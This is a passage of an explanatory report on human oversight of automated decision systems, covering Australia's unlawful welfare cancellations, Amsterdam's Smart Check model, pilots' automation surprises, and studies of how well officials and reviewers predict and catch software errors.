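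The second report also found that Services Australia and DEWR overturned a high share of the providers' decisions, and that providers sent Services Australia too little information about people's circumstances. Officials who are given a new discretion will therefore need fuller information about those circumstances, as well as a new option in the software.

Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. The software can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. The provision behind the 964 unlawful cancellations remains on hold. Simon Duggan, the head of DEWR, expected it to return in the first quarter of 2027, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He said the government had promised to involve humans in key decisions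 and to use discretion properly where the law requires it. He told a Senate committee that the delay was longer because this work was more complex, the Shepparton News reported.

Welfare groups objected to the restart. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) said in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that in one year before the pause, the agencies had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules that have now resumed. The statement also quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. That is far more than 964, but it is the network's own analysis, and the Ombudsman's two investigations centred on a different provision. The estimate also does not show how many people would have kept their payments if the software had followed the law. For example, someone denied two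 of their 28 days was worse off only if they would have reconnected in those two days.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, claims that the resumed cancellations happen without human oversight. In the statement, Duggan promised IT changes, better guidance for decision-makers and extra safeguards for these cancellations, but discussed human involvement only for the provisions still on hold.

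The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and bias in automated employment services. DEWR has still not issued it. The department had a draft in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it after the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that had used averaged income data to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. DEWR wanted to wait for rules covering the whole government. It consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

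### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Australian software followed written rules, so it gave the same result for the same facts until someone changed the code. A statistical score's weights also stay fixed, but its performance depends on how closely new applicants resemble the people whose data developers used to build it.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, 2025) describes how the city tried to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model, Smart Check, used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. Its developers trained it on past investigations, and at first it wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced this gap by reweighting the training cases. But in a live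 pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Bias can change while the model stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score flags everyone who has had three or more recent addresses. In the old files, this applies to 20% of honest Dutch applicants and 20% of honest foreign applicants, so the score wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. Then a housing shortage forces many young Dutch people to move between sublets, and the share of honest Dutch applicants it flags rises to 26%. The score now wrongly flags Dutch applicants at a higher rate than foreign applicants, though it does not use nationality.

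The gap could also be due to chance. If a pilot includes 300 honest applicants from each group and the true rate is 20% for both, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. An office that sees such a gap in a short pilot cannot tell whether the population has changed, the original correction never worked, or the sample was unusual.

Another possible cause in Smart Check's case is that the people in past investigations differed from those in the pilot from the start. The investigations covered people whom caseworkers had found worth investigating, while the pilot covered new applications.

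The new bias against Dutch applicants and women would have been hard to predict. But the city could foresee that results from old files might not hold for new applicants, and it ran a pilot, measured the bias again and stopped. DEWR had no comparable check on its cancellations after the law changed.

### Which failures the operator could have foreseen

Documents written before the harm, or before it ended, are better evidence of whether a failure was foreseeable than later judgments, because after a failure it is easy to believe that anyone should have seen it coming. The Australian records contain warnings from before or during the harm for some of the failures but not for others.

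| Failure | Change behind it | Earliest warning on record |
|---|---|---|
| Too long in the Penalty Zone, first defect | None, present at launch | IT staff identified it in April 2020 |
| Too long in the Penalty Zone, second defect | Policy changes of December 2020 | IT staff identified it in June 2021 |
| 99 wrongful penalties | Repair of August and September 2023 | None before February 2024 |
| Penalty Zone before the assessment was complete | None, present at launch | None before May 2024 |
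| 985 unlawful cancellations | Law of April 2022 | Services Australia's question of April 2021 |
| 45 cancellations during a pause | Order to stop, September 2024 | None about this fault, but DEWR knew of earlier errors |

After 2020 and 2021, IT staff knew that the first two defects kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and it was easy to foresee that some of those people would receive penalties. DEWR needed a way to get that knowledge from IT staff to someone who could stop the penalties.

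The unlawful cancellations could also have been foreseen by comparing one amended section with one automatic step. Services Australia had asked about the relevant word a year in advance, and DEWR had more than ten months between the bill's introduction and its commencement to adapt the software. This case supports Kroll, who blames such failures on the people in charge rather than the software's complexity.

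The faulty repair gives Parnas more support. Its harm came from a combination of the new code, the old code and the removal of a demerit, and nobody is on record as having expected it. A programmer could have predicted that repairing such tangled code might cause trouble, which was a good reason to watch the affected cases closely, but predicting this particular fault would have been much harder. Regression tests that included someone whose demerit had been removed might still have caught it before release.

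An experiment could test these judgements. Researchers would give teams of lawyers and programmers who do not know the case the 2021 bill and a description of the old decision screen, and ask them what would go wrong. They would also include amendments that had caused no trouble, because a team that flags every amendment would find the real fault but would not help an office decide which changes to examine closely. If most teams picked out the change from "must" to "may" and passed over most of the harmless amendments, the failure was foreseeable with ordinary care. Researchers could run the same test on the code from before and after the 2023 repair.

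Operators can also collect this evidence as they go. Before a change takes effect, staff would write down which results should change and by roughly how much, then compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast should come from someone who has read the new law but did not draft it. DEWR's policy team would have predicted no change in 2022, and the figures would have matched that prediction.

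A reader of the act would have expected officials to spare at least some people whose excuses they had rejected. At about 36 cancellations a month, 100 such cases would have passed through the system by the end of June 2022, with nobody spared. By the 3/*n* rule, this would have put the rate at which officials used their discretion below about 3%. Officials might have considered every penalty appropriate, but a phone call to one of them would have been enough to find out that the software gave them no choice.

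## How well people predict the systems they operate

Researchers measure how well people predict software by showing them a case, asking what the software will output, and comparing their answers with the actual output. An office that writes down its forecasts can score them in much the same way. A high score can mislead, because people can do well without knowing anything about the software.

### A score of 95% that foresees nothing

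Suppose the software approves 950 of 1,000 claims and refuses the rest. Someone who always guesses "approve" is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the 50 refusals.

An experienced official looks at the same claims and expects the software to refuse 70. It refuses 30 of those and approves the other 40. She correctly predicts 910 approvals and 30 refusals, so her raw score is 94%. This is lower than the blind guesser's score, although she predicted 60% of the refusals. A fairer score averages the share of approvals and the share of refusals that each person predicted. The guesser gets 50% (all the approvals, none of the refusals) and the official gets 78%.

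Knowledge of the law can inflate a score too. If the software decides 95% of claims correctly, a lawyer who has never seen it can score 95% by predicting the right decision each time. She mispredicts the other 5%, which are the errors that oversight is supposed to find. Researchers can correct for this by testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. If there are only two possible outputs, the lawyer then scores 50%, and a higher score shows some knowledge of the software's mistakes.

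How well people predict a system also depends on the type of question. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and predict what the output would be if the case were changed in a given way. An official needs counterfactual simulation when a claimant asks whether she would lose the benefit if she worked two more hours.

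### What pilots ask about their autopilots

Much of the evidence on trained operators comes from airline pilots. A modern airliner's automation can fly most of a route the pilots have entered, while they watch and step in when necessary. The NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi compares this job to supervising a coffee machine through the night (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). The supervisor has to know which state the machine is in, which state comes next and what might prevent the change.

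An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. According to *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, Earl Wiener, a specialist in cockpit automation, summed up the experience in 1988 as pilots asking what the automation is doing, what it will do next and why it is behaving that way.

Only the middle question is about prediction, but a pilot who cannot answer the other two will often get it wrong. Sherry and colleagues give the example of a wheel that sets how fast the aircraft climbs or descends. Normally, when a pilot turns the wheel, the aircraft goes to the selected altitude at the new rate. If the autopilot has already begun to level off, the same turn makes the aircraft fly away from that altitude. Nothing on the control panel shows the difference, so the pilot has to know the autopilot's mode, which is the setting that determines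 what the automation controls and its targets.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe surprises they had experienced with the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. They received 135 replies. Pilots reported 28 cases in which the system changed mode without their command. Another 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected because three slightly different versions of the software were in use.

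In one incident, the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to stay at 29,000. The crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. A benefits program can surprise its operator in the same way when one field in a claimant's record is out of date.

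With only 15% of the pilots replying, the survey shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested what 20 pilots knew about the automation during an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. They designed the flight around the problems from the survey and asked the pilots along the way what the system would do.

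Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Less common situations were much harder:

| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name the two main mode indications that appear during take-off | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
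| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The autothrottle controls engine power. During take-off, at speeds below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to abort the take-off has to switch it off. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. One of the four who got it right thought he was following standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left the autothrottle on. An operator can therefore do the right thing without being able to predict the system.

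Time pressure does not explain most of these results. The researchers told the pilots not to hurry with the computer and asked hypothetical questions during quiet parts of the flight. They also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. They were looking at the right display, but the only sign of the failure was that some markings had disappeared. Staff in a benefits office may find it just as hard to notice that the software never sent a letter.

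The pilots also seemed to overestimate their knowledge. They had more trouble in the simulator than the survey answers had suggested, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots can go a long time without discovering such gaps, because they stick to the methods they know and the situations that would expose the gaps are rare.

The pilots were volunteers flying one type of aircraft more than 30 years ago, and the researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble. The figures therefore do not show how often pilots mispredict the automation on an ordinary flight.

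### Does experience help?

In a later and larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed questionnaires from 178 airline pilots. They asked each pilot to explain three of five scenarios in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew. The share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable ranged from 83% for the easiest scenario to 21% for the hardest.

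In the easiest scenario, the aircraft turned too late and overshot the line to the runway. A pilot flying by hand could make the same error, so the cause was familiar. The two hardest scenarios depended on how the flight computer stores data and calculates a path, most of which pilots cannot see. If this holds for public offices, officials who used to calculate awards by hand should understand a program that follows the same steps, but that experience will not help them understand a statistical score.

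The pilots' performance was not related to their years of flying or their experience with automation. The captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours and the first officers about 2,400. In the simulator, too, experienced pilots clearly outperformed trainees on only three tasks. A pilot who never learns why the automation did something can't improve with practice, and neither can an official who never hears which decisions were later overturned.

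Explaining a surprise is different from predicting it, and Mauro and colleagues included scenarios that did not apply to every pilot's current aircraft. Still, a pilot who cannot explain an event even after hearing what happened probably would not have predicted it.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. Part of the airport's landing guidance was out of service, so the crew had to land by sight. The pilot at the controls, a captain in training on the 777, told investigators that this had made him "very concerned", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing.

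The American accident investigators reconstructed what the crew and the automation did, in the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and in the longer accident report that Albright quotes in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*:

1. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet, the altitude planned for an abandoned landing. The aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot began to climb.
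2. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls the aircraft's speed.
3. The display in front of each pilot showed the change to HOLD, but none of the three noticed.
4. The crew switched off the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at once. If they had, the autothrottle would have started controlling the speed again. The NTSB found that the 777 manuals did not mention the practice of switching both off and on again.
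5. With the engines at idle, the speed fell to 109 knots, well below the 137 that the crew had selected. The instructor pushed the throttles forward when the aircraft was less than 100 feet up, which was too late.

Roger Cox, one of the investigators, writes that the autothrottle worked as designed (Cox, *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, 2014). It normally switches itself on when the aircraft gets too slow, and all three pilots were counting on that. They did not know that it does not do this in HOLD. Their expectation had probably been correct on almost every earlier flight, much as someone who always guesses "approve" is correct about almost every claim.

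Many other 777 pilots who spoke to the investigators did not know about the exception either. Albright reports that one of the airline's examiners gave the investigators a wrong answer about how the autothrottle behaves. Boeing's manual was unclear, the training slides left the exception out, and the simulator session showed the automatic switch-on but not the exception. One instructor had come across the exception and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying that day, but nobody put his warning into the airline's manuals or passed it to Boeing.

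The wrong prediction was only part of the cause. The crew also managed the descent badly, did not watch the speed and abandoned the landing too late, and the NTSB lists fatigue as a contributing factor. Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted in the 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots, on a clear day with the runway in view. The pilots could have seen that something was wrong by looking at the speed, even without knowing about HOLD.

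### How far pilots resemble caseworkers

Like pilots, caseworkers use software that handles routine cases well, so they seldom see it do something unexpected. Their training may also cover the normal procedure but not the exceptions. In both jobs, a display can show the current result without showing the rule that produced it.

Pilots have more chances than caseworkers to learn how their systems behave. They train in simulators, where instructors can stage rare events, and when an aircraft flies the wrong way, they discover their mistake within seconds or minutes. A caseworker may never learn that an award was wrong, because the claimant complains to another office or does not complain at all. If trained pilots have such gaps in their knowledge, most caseworkers probably have them too.

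Caseworkers have more time than pilots, who often have to anticipate what the automation will do because they may be unable to correct it afterwards. An official who receives a proposed refusal can usually read the file and decide the claim afresh. Poor prediction is therefore less dangerous in a benefits office, provided that no decision takes effect before someone has read the file. Where a payment stops automatically, as in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the official's position is closer to the pilot's.

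Barshi wants designers to show which state a system is in, which change is coming and which conditions for that change have not been met. A screen in a British jobcentre could have shown that two of Danielle Johnson's paydays fell in the current assessment period and none in the next. That would have given staff a reason to warn her, even if they did not know the formula for Universal Credit.

### Predicting a model whose weights are visible

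Rudin argues for readable models partly on the grounds that people understand them better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who guessed the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model.

The model priced each apartment by multiplying its features by weights and adding up the results. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a version that used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or a version that used eight. Some people in each group saw the weights and others did not. Both versions gave the same prices for all the apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model. Each person practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they predicted the model's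 price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best. This supports Rudin, but only for a very short formula. In a later, unplanned analysis, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model. Publishing a long formula may therefore not help officials predict its results.

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Suppose a model prices apartments by starting at $200,000 and adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Anyone can work out that it will price a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.95 million, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in such a small home. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's weights were less likely to correct its prices for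 apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the weights had distracted people.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they had little time to learn the model. A caseworker who uses the same eight-feature score every day for a year might predict it better.

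### Do explanations help people foresee the next output?

When a model is too complicated to read, developers often add software that explains its individual outputs. Hase and Bansal tested whether these explanations help people predict what the model will do next. They trained 32 students and gave them one of two models to predict. One classified film reviews as positive or not, and the other estimated from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

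In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The test was balanced between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so nobody could succeed by giving the correct answer each time.

Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted 69.7% of outputs in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. Each model had only two possible outputs, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The students had therefore learned something from the examples alone, but they still mispredicted about a third of the outputs.

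Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Only two showed a clear benefit:

- LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a short list of weighted features, raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points.
- An explanation that showed students the most similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points.

Even these gains are uncertain. The main results contain 20 comparisons, and about one of them would have looked significant by chance even if no explanation had helped. The students also saw the same examples and predicted the same cases twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice. But the study was small, with margins of error of about nine points for many of the comparisons, so it could also have missed a useful effect. The students' ratings did not indicate which explanations helped them, so an office that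 chooses an explanation tool by asking staff whether they like it may pick one that doesn't help.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews other early experiments and reports mixed results. In one, highlighting the relevant parts of a picture did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. Another found some explanations useful when people had to predict an output from the explanation alone. But Hase and Bansal point out that explaining the same case people are asked to predict can give away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's estimated probability for each output. An official who sees such an explanation can tell what the software has decided, but may still be unable to predict its decision on the next file.

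### Guessing where a language model will succeed

Knowing which tasks a language model can do well is more useful to an official than predicting the exact words of an answer, which is rarely necessary. People usually judge what a model can do well by trying a few tasks. To study how people draw such conclusions, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, covering 79 kinds of task, of how people who had seen a model get one question right or wrong changed their expectations about another.

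People did this consistently enough for a separate program to predict their judgements. But the models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

An invented example shows how a better model can lead to more harm. An official has 100 letters to sort. A weak model would misread 20 of them, but she can see that it is weak and gives it only the 50 simplest, of which it misreads two. A stronger model would misread only ten of the 100. Its good answers impress her, so she gives it 80 letters, and it misreads eight. With the stronger model, she sorts 30 fewer letters by hand, but six more are misread. If avoiding one mistake is worth sorting more than five letters by hand, she was better off with the weak model.

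People may predict software poorly because they judge it as they would judge a colleague. Someone who can write a good legal argument can usually also copy a date correctly, so a manager who has seen the argument doesn't check the date. A language model may write the argument well and still get the date wrong.

A successful demonstration is weak evidence that a model is accurate. If a model reads ten randomly chosen letters correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is even weaker if the vendor chose the letters.

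The study is from June 2024, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Later models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but that alone does not make the remaining mistakes easier to foresee. Prediction is also difficult because identical runs of the software can give different answers, as they did in Yorke's test, so someone who memorised every answer from one run would still mispredict some in the next.

Agentic AI is even harder to predict, because an official has to foresee a series of steps. If she predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes at different steps are independent, she will predict all of a ten-step process correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

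### Testing officials on their own software

The pilots, students and online participants in these studies were not public officials, so staff in a benefits office might score differently. An office could test how well its own staff predict its system by using files that auditors have already checked.

Researchers would select 100 decisions: 25 correct approvals, 25 correct refusals, 25 wrong approvals and 25 wrong refusals. Officials who use the software would read each file with the result removed, write down what they think the software decided, and say how sure they are. Officials who know the law but have never used the software would do the same.

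Someone who always answers "approve" scores only 50 on this test, and so does someone who always gives the legally correct decision. If the regular users average 65 and the others 50, the users have learned something about the software's mistakes. If both groups average about 50, the users know the law but not the software. Luck can move one person's score by up to ten points, so the study would need several dozen officials and more than one set of files. Officials who say they are 90% sure should be right nine times out of ten, so comparing their stated confidence with their accuracy would show whether they share the pilots' tendency to overestimate what they know.

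This part of the study measures case prediction. For weak-spot prediction, researchers would ask officials to name the kinds of claim the software is most likely to get wrong, then audit a random sample of those claims and another of the rest. If 5% of decisions are wrong among the kinds they name and 1% among the rest, the officials can tell auditors where to look, even if they predict individual cases badly. For rate prediction, before the yearly audit, managers would write down the error rate they expect it to find. The office would repeat all three measurements after each change in the law or the software, because what staff learned before the change may no longer be true.

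Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to notice unexpected results. If experienced users score no better than the others, the office can't expect them to do this unaided. It would have to show them something to compare each result with, such as the claimant's previous award or a separate calculation from a simple spreadsheet.

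## Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

An official who cannot predict the software may still recognise a wrong result when she sees it. Researchers have studied this in child-protection offices, online experiments and workshops, and their findings conflict. The findings are also easy to misread, because a reviewer can fail either by accepting a wrong decision or by overturning a right one.

### Two error rates

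Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. She corrects 120 of the wrong decisions (60%) and misses 80. She also overturns 490 of the 9,800 correct ones (5%). Her review increases the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570.

This reviewer catches most errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right decisions. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so only about 20% of her 610 changes are improvements.

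If *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors, the limits are:

| Software's error rate | Share of right decisions she can overturn before review does harm |
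|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 60% |

A reviewer who improves the decisions of an inaccurate system can make those of an accurate one worse. When a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, even a reviewer who corrects every error will introduce more errors than they remove by overturning more than about 2% of the right decisions.

Telling a reviewer to be more critical may not help, because a more suspicious reviewer usually overturns more right decisions as well as more wrong ones. If she overturned decisions only when she was sure, she might correct 30% of the errors (60) and overturn 0.5% of the right decisions (49). That would leave 189 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the 200 without review.

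An office can do better by choosing which decisions the reviewer checks. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, and these include 160 of the 200 errors. If she reviews only the refusals, and still corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct decisions, she corrects 96 errors and adds 42, which leaves 146. Requiring a colleague to approve her changes also helps. If she reviews all 10,000 decisions, and the colleague approves 90% of her good changes and blocks 80% of her bad ones, 190 errors remain.

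A wrongful refusal may be worse than a wrongful payment, since a family refused support can lose its home, while a wrongful payment costs the state some money. In the first example, the reviewer adds 490 errors and corrects 120, so leaving aside her salary, review is worthwhile if an error she corrects does more than about four times as much harm as one she adds.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which lowers *d*. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, which raises *f*. An office that tries to reduce only automation bias may increase algorithm aversion.

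### Watching a system that is usually right

Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, which is part of the classic explanation of why *d* tends to be low. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches, and takes over when something goes wrong.

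Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also hard. Operators lose skills they do not use, and they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Yet they have to step in when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

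Bainbridge also thought that checking a computer's decisions was "an impossible task", even for a trained operator. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the two disagree, it is unclear whose answer should count.

Not all of this applies to a benefits office. A caseworker opens one file after another, so the half-hour limit does not apply to her directly. She can also often check whether the software's result is right by reading a payslip. But she can lose the habit of working out awards herself, and after 500 correct results she may read the next file less closely. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

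Later writers have called this difficulty the control problem and extended it to machine learning. They split it into four parts: the software may weigh more factors than a reviewer can follow, her attention drifts, she comes to assume that the system is right, and her skills go out of date. This trust in the system is worst when other work competes for her attention, as it does for most caseworkers. It largely disappears when a system is plainly unreliable, because people then keep checking, and it matters little when a system is almost never wrong. The danger is in systems that seem reliable but still make a significant number of mistakes.

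Better software can still be safer when its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose poor software gets 2,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 400. Better software gets 200 wrong and a bored reviewer catches 30%, leaving 140. Claimants are better off with the second arrangement, even before counting the correct decisions each reviewer wrongly overturns. The risk is that the better software's error rate later rises. If a change in the law raises it to 10% and the reviewer still catches only 30%, 700 errors get through.

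One remedy is to divide the decision so that the official makes part of it, and neither the official nor the program has to check the other's work. A program can add up a claimant's income, which it does almost faultlessly, while the official decides whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

### A fault on a child-protection hotline

The best evidence that officials can catch wrong outputs comes from an accident in Allegheny County, the exception that Green reported. Hotline staff there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. Since August 2016, software has used public records about the family to give them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. When the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software labels the report for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's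 approval to close it.

The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed score and the corrected one.

| Reports | Share that staff sent for investigation |
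|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports with the mandatory label only because of a wrong score | 57% |

The investigators' findings support the staff's decisions. Of the reports scored 11 to 15 that staff sent for investigation, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to send it for investigation whatever the screen showed, even if the score was more than 12 points too low.

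The score left out what the caller had told staff and the family's correct history, which staff could still see by opening the records themselves. They only had to judge the report on this evidence and not defer to a low score, whether or not they realized the score was wrong.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high, so they were better at protecting children whom the software had overlooked than at sparing families an unnecessary investigation. They closed 43% of the reports that mistakenly carried the mandatory label, compared with 34% of all reports with the label. In the middle of the scale, a score that was too high made little difference to their decisions.

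Staff would also have been unaffected by the software's errors if they had ignored it, but they used it at least in part. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% overall after the launch, but rose from 58% to 71% among reports that would have received the mandatory label.

The study was not an experiment, and it used the software's own corrected score as the right one, though that score can also be wrong about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. People who have only worked with the score might not do as well, the same worry Bainbridge reported about later generations of operators.

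### A trial with 4,681 children

A randomized trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence about a similar tool, though on a slightly different question. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied a large county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could look up a risk score only for randomly selected families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

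Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that chance would produce a little less than 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial but not how to combine them, so the index result deserves some caution.

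The teams looked up the score in at least 73% of cases, but they did not simply follow it. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and their total number of investigations did not change, but they shifted their investigations towards children who were in more danger. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew the teams' attention to changes in a family's circumstances, perhaps because piecing together the family's history took less effort.

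The teams had plenty to correct in the scores. The score did not reflect the current allegation because the software had no access to the text of new reports. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore get a low score, although state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history could get a high score even when the new report did not describe abuse. At the top score of 20, the predicted chance of foster care was still only 48%, so more than half of those children would be expected to stay at home. The two error rates favour review under these conditions.

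The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It could not test the software acting alone, which Grimon and Mills say was legally and practically impossible. They instead used the data to estimate how the score alone would have performed, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. The estimate is plausible but is weaker evidence than the randomized result.

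### When people follow bad advice

Other experiments are less encouraging. In experiments that Green and Yiling Chen reported in 2019, people recruited online judged how likely defendants were to offend again. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), those given a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people may do better with such predictions than without them, but still do worse than the predictions alone. On average, people's changes to the predictions made the results worse.

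Online participants have no experience of bail decisions and nothing at stake, but judges can show a similar pattern. According to research cited in the same paper, Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the software had no clear effect on the racial gap in investigations.

A series of Dutch experiments separated automation bias from prejudice. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias in this sense. But in the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic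 minority, whatever the prediction's source. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually careful about discrimination.

In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy make lending or hiring decisions with a recommendation from software. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

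A reviewer who looks at one applicant at a time would struggle to notice discrimination. If a program rejects 30% of women and 20% of equally qualified men, no single rejection reveals the difference. A reviewer's failure to spot discrimination is therefore weaker evidence against case review than a failure to notice a wrong income would be.

Training may help reviewers catch wrong decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging how far to rely on AI. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the academy also selects its cadets. The cadets were also in an experiment, without the queue of 80 files that a reviewer may face.

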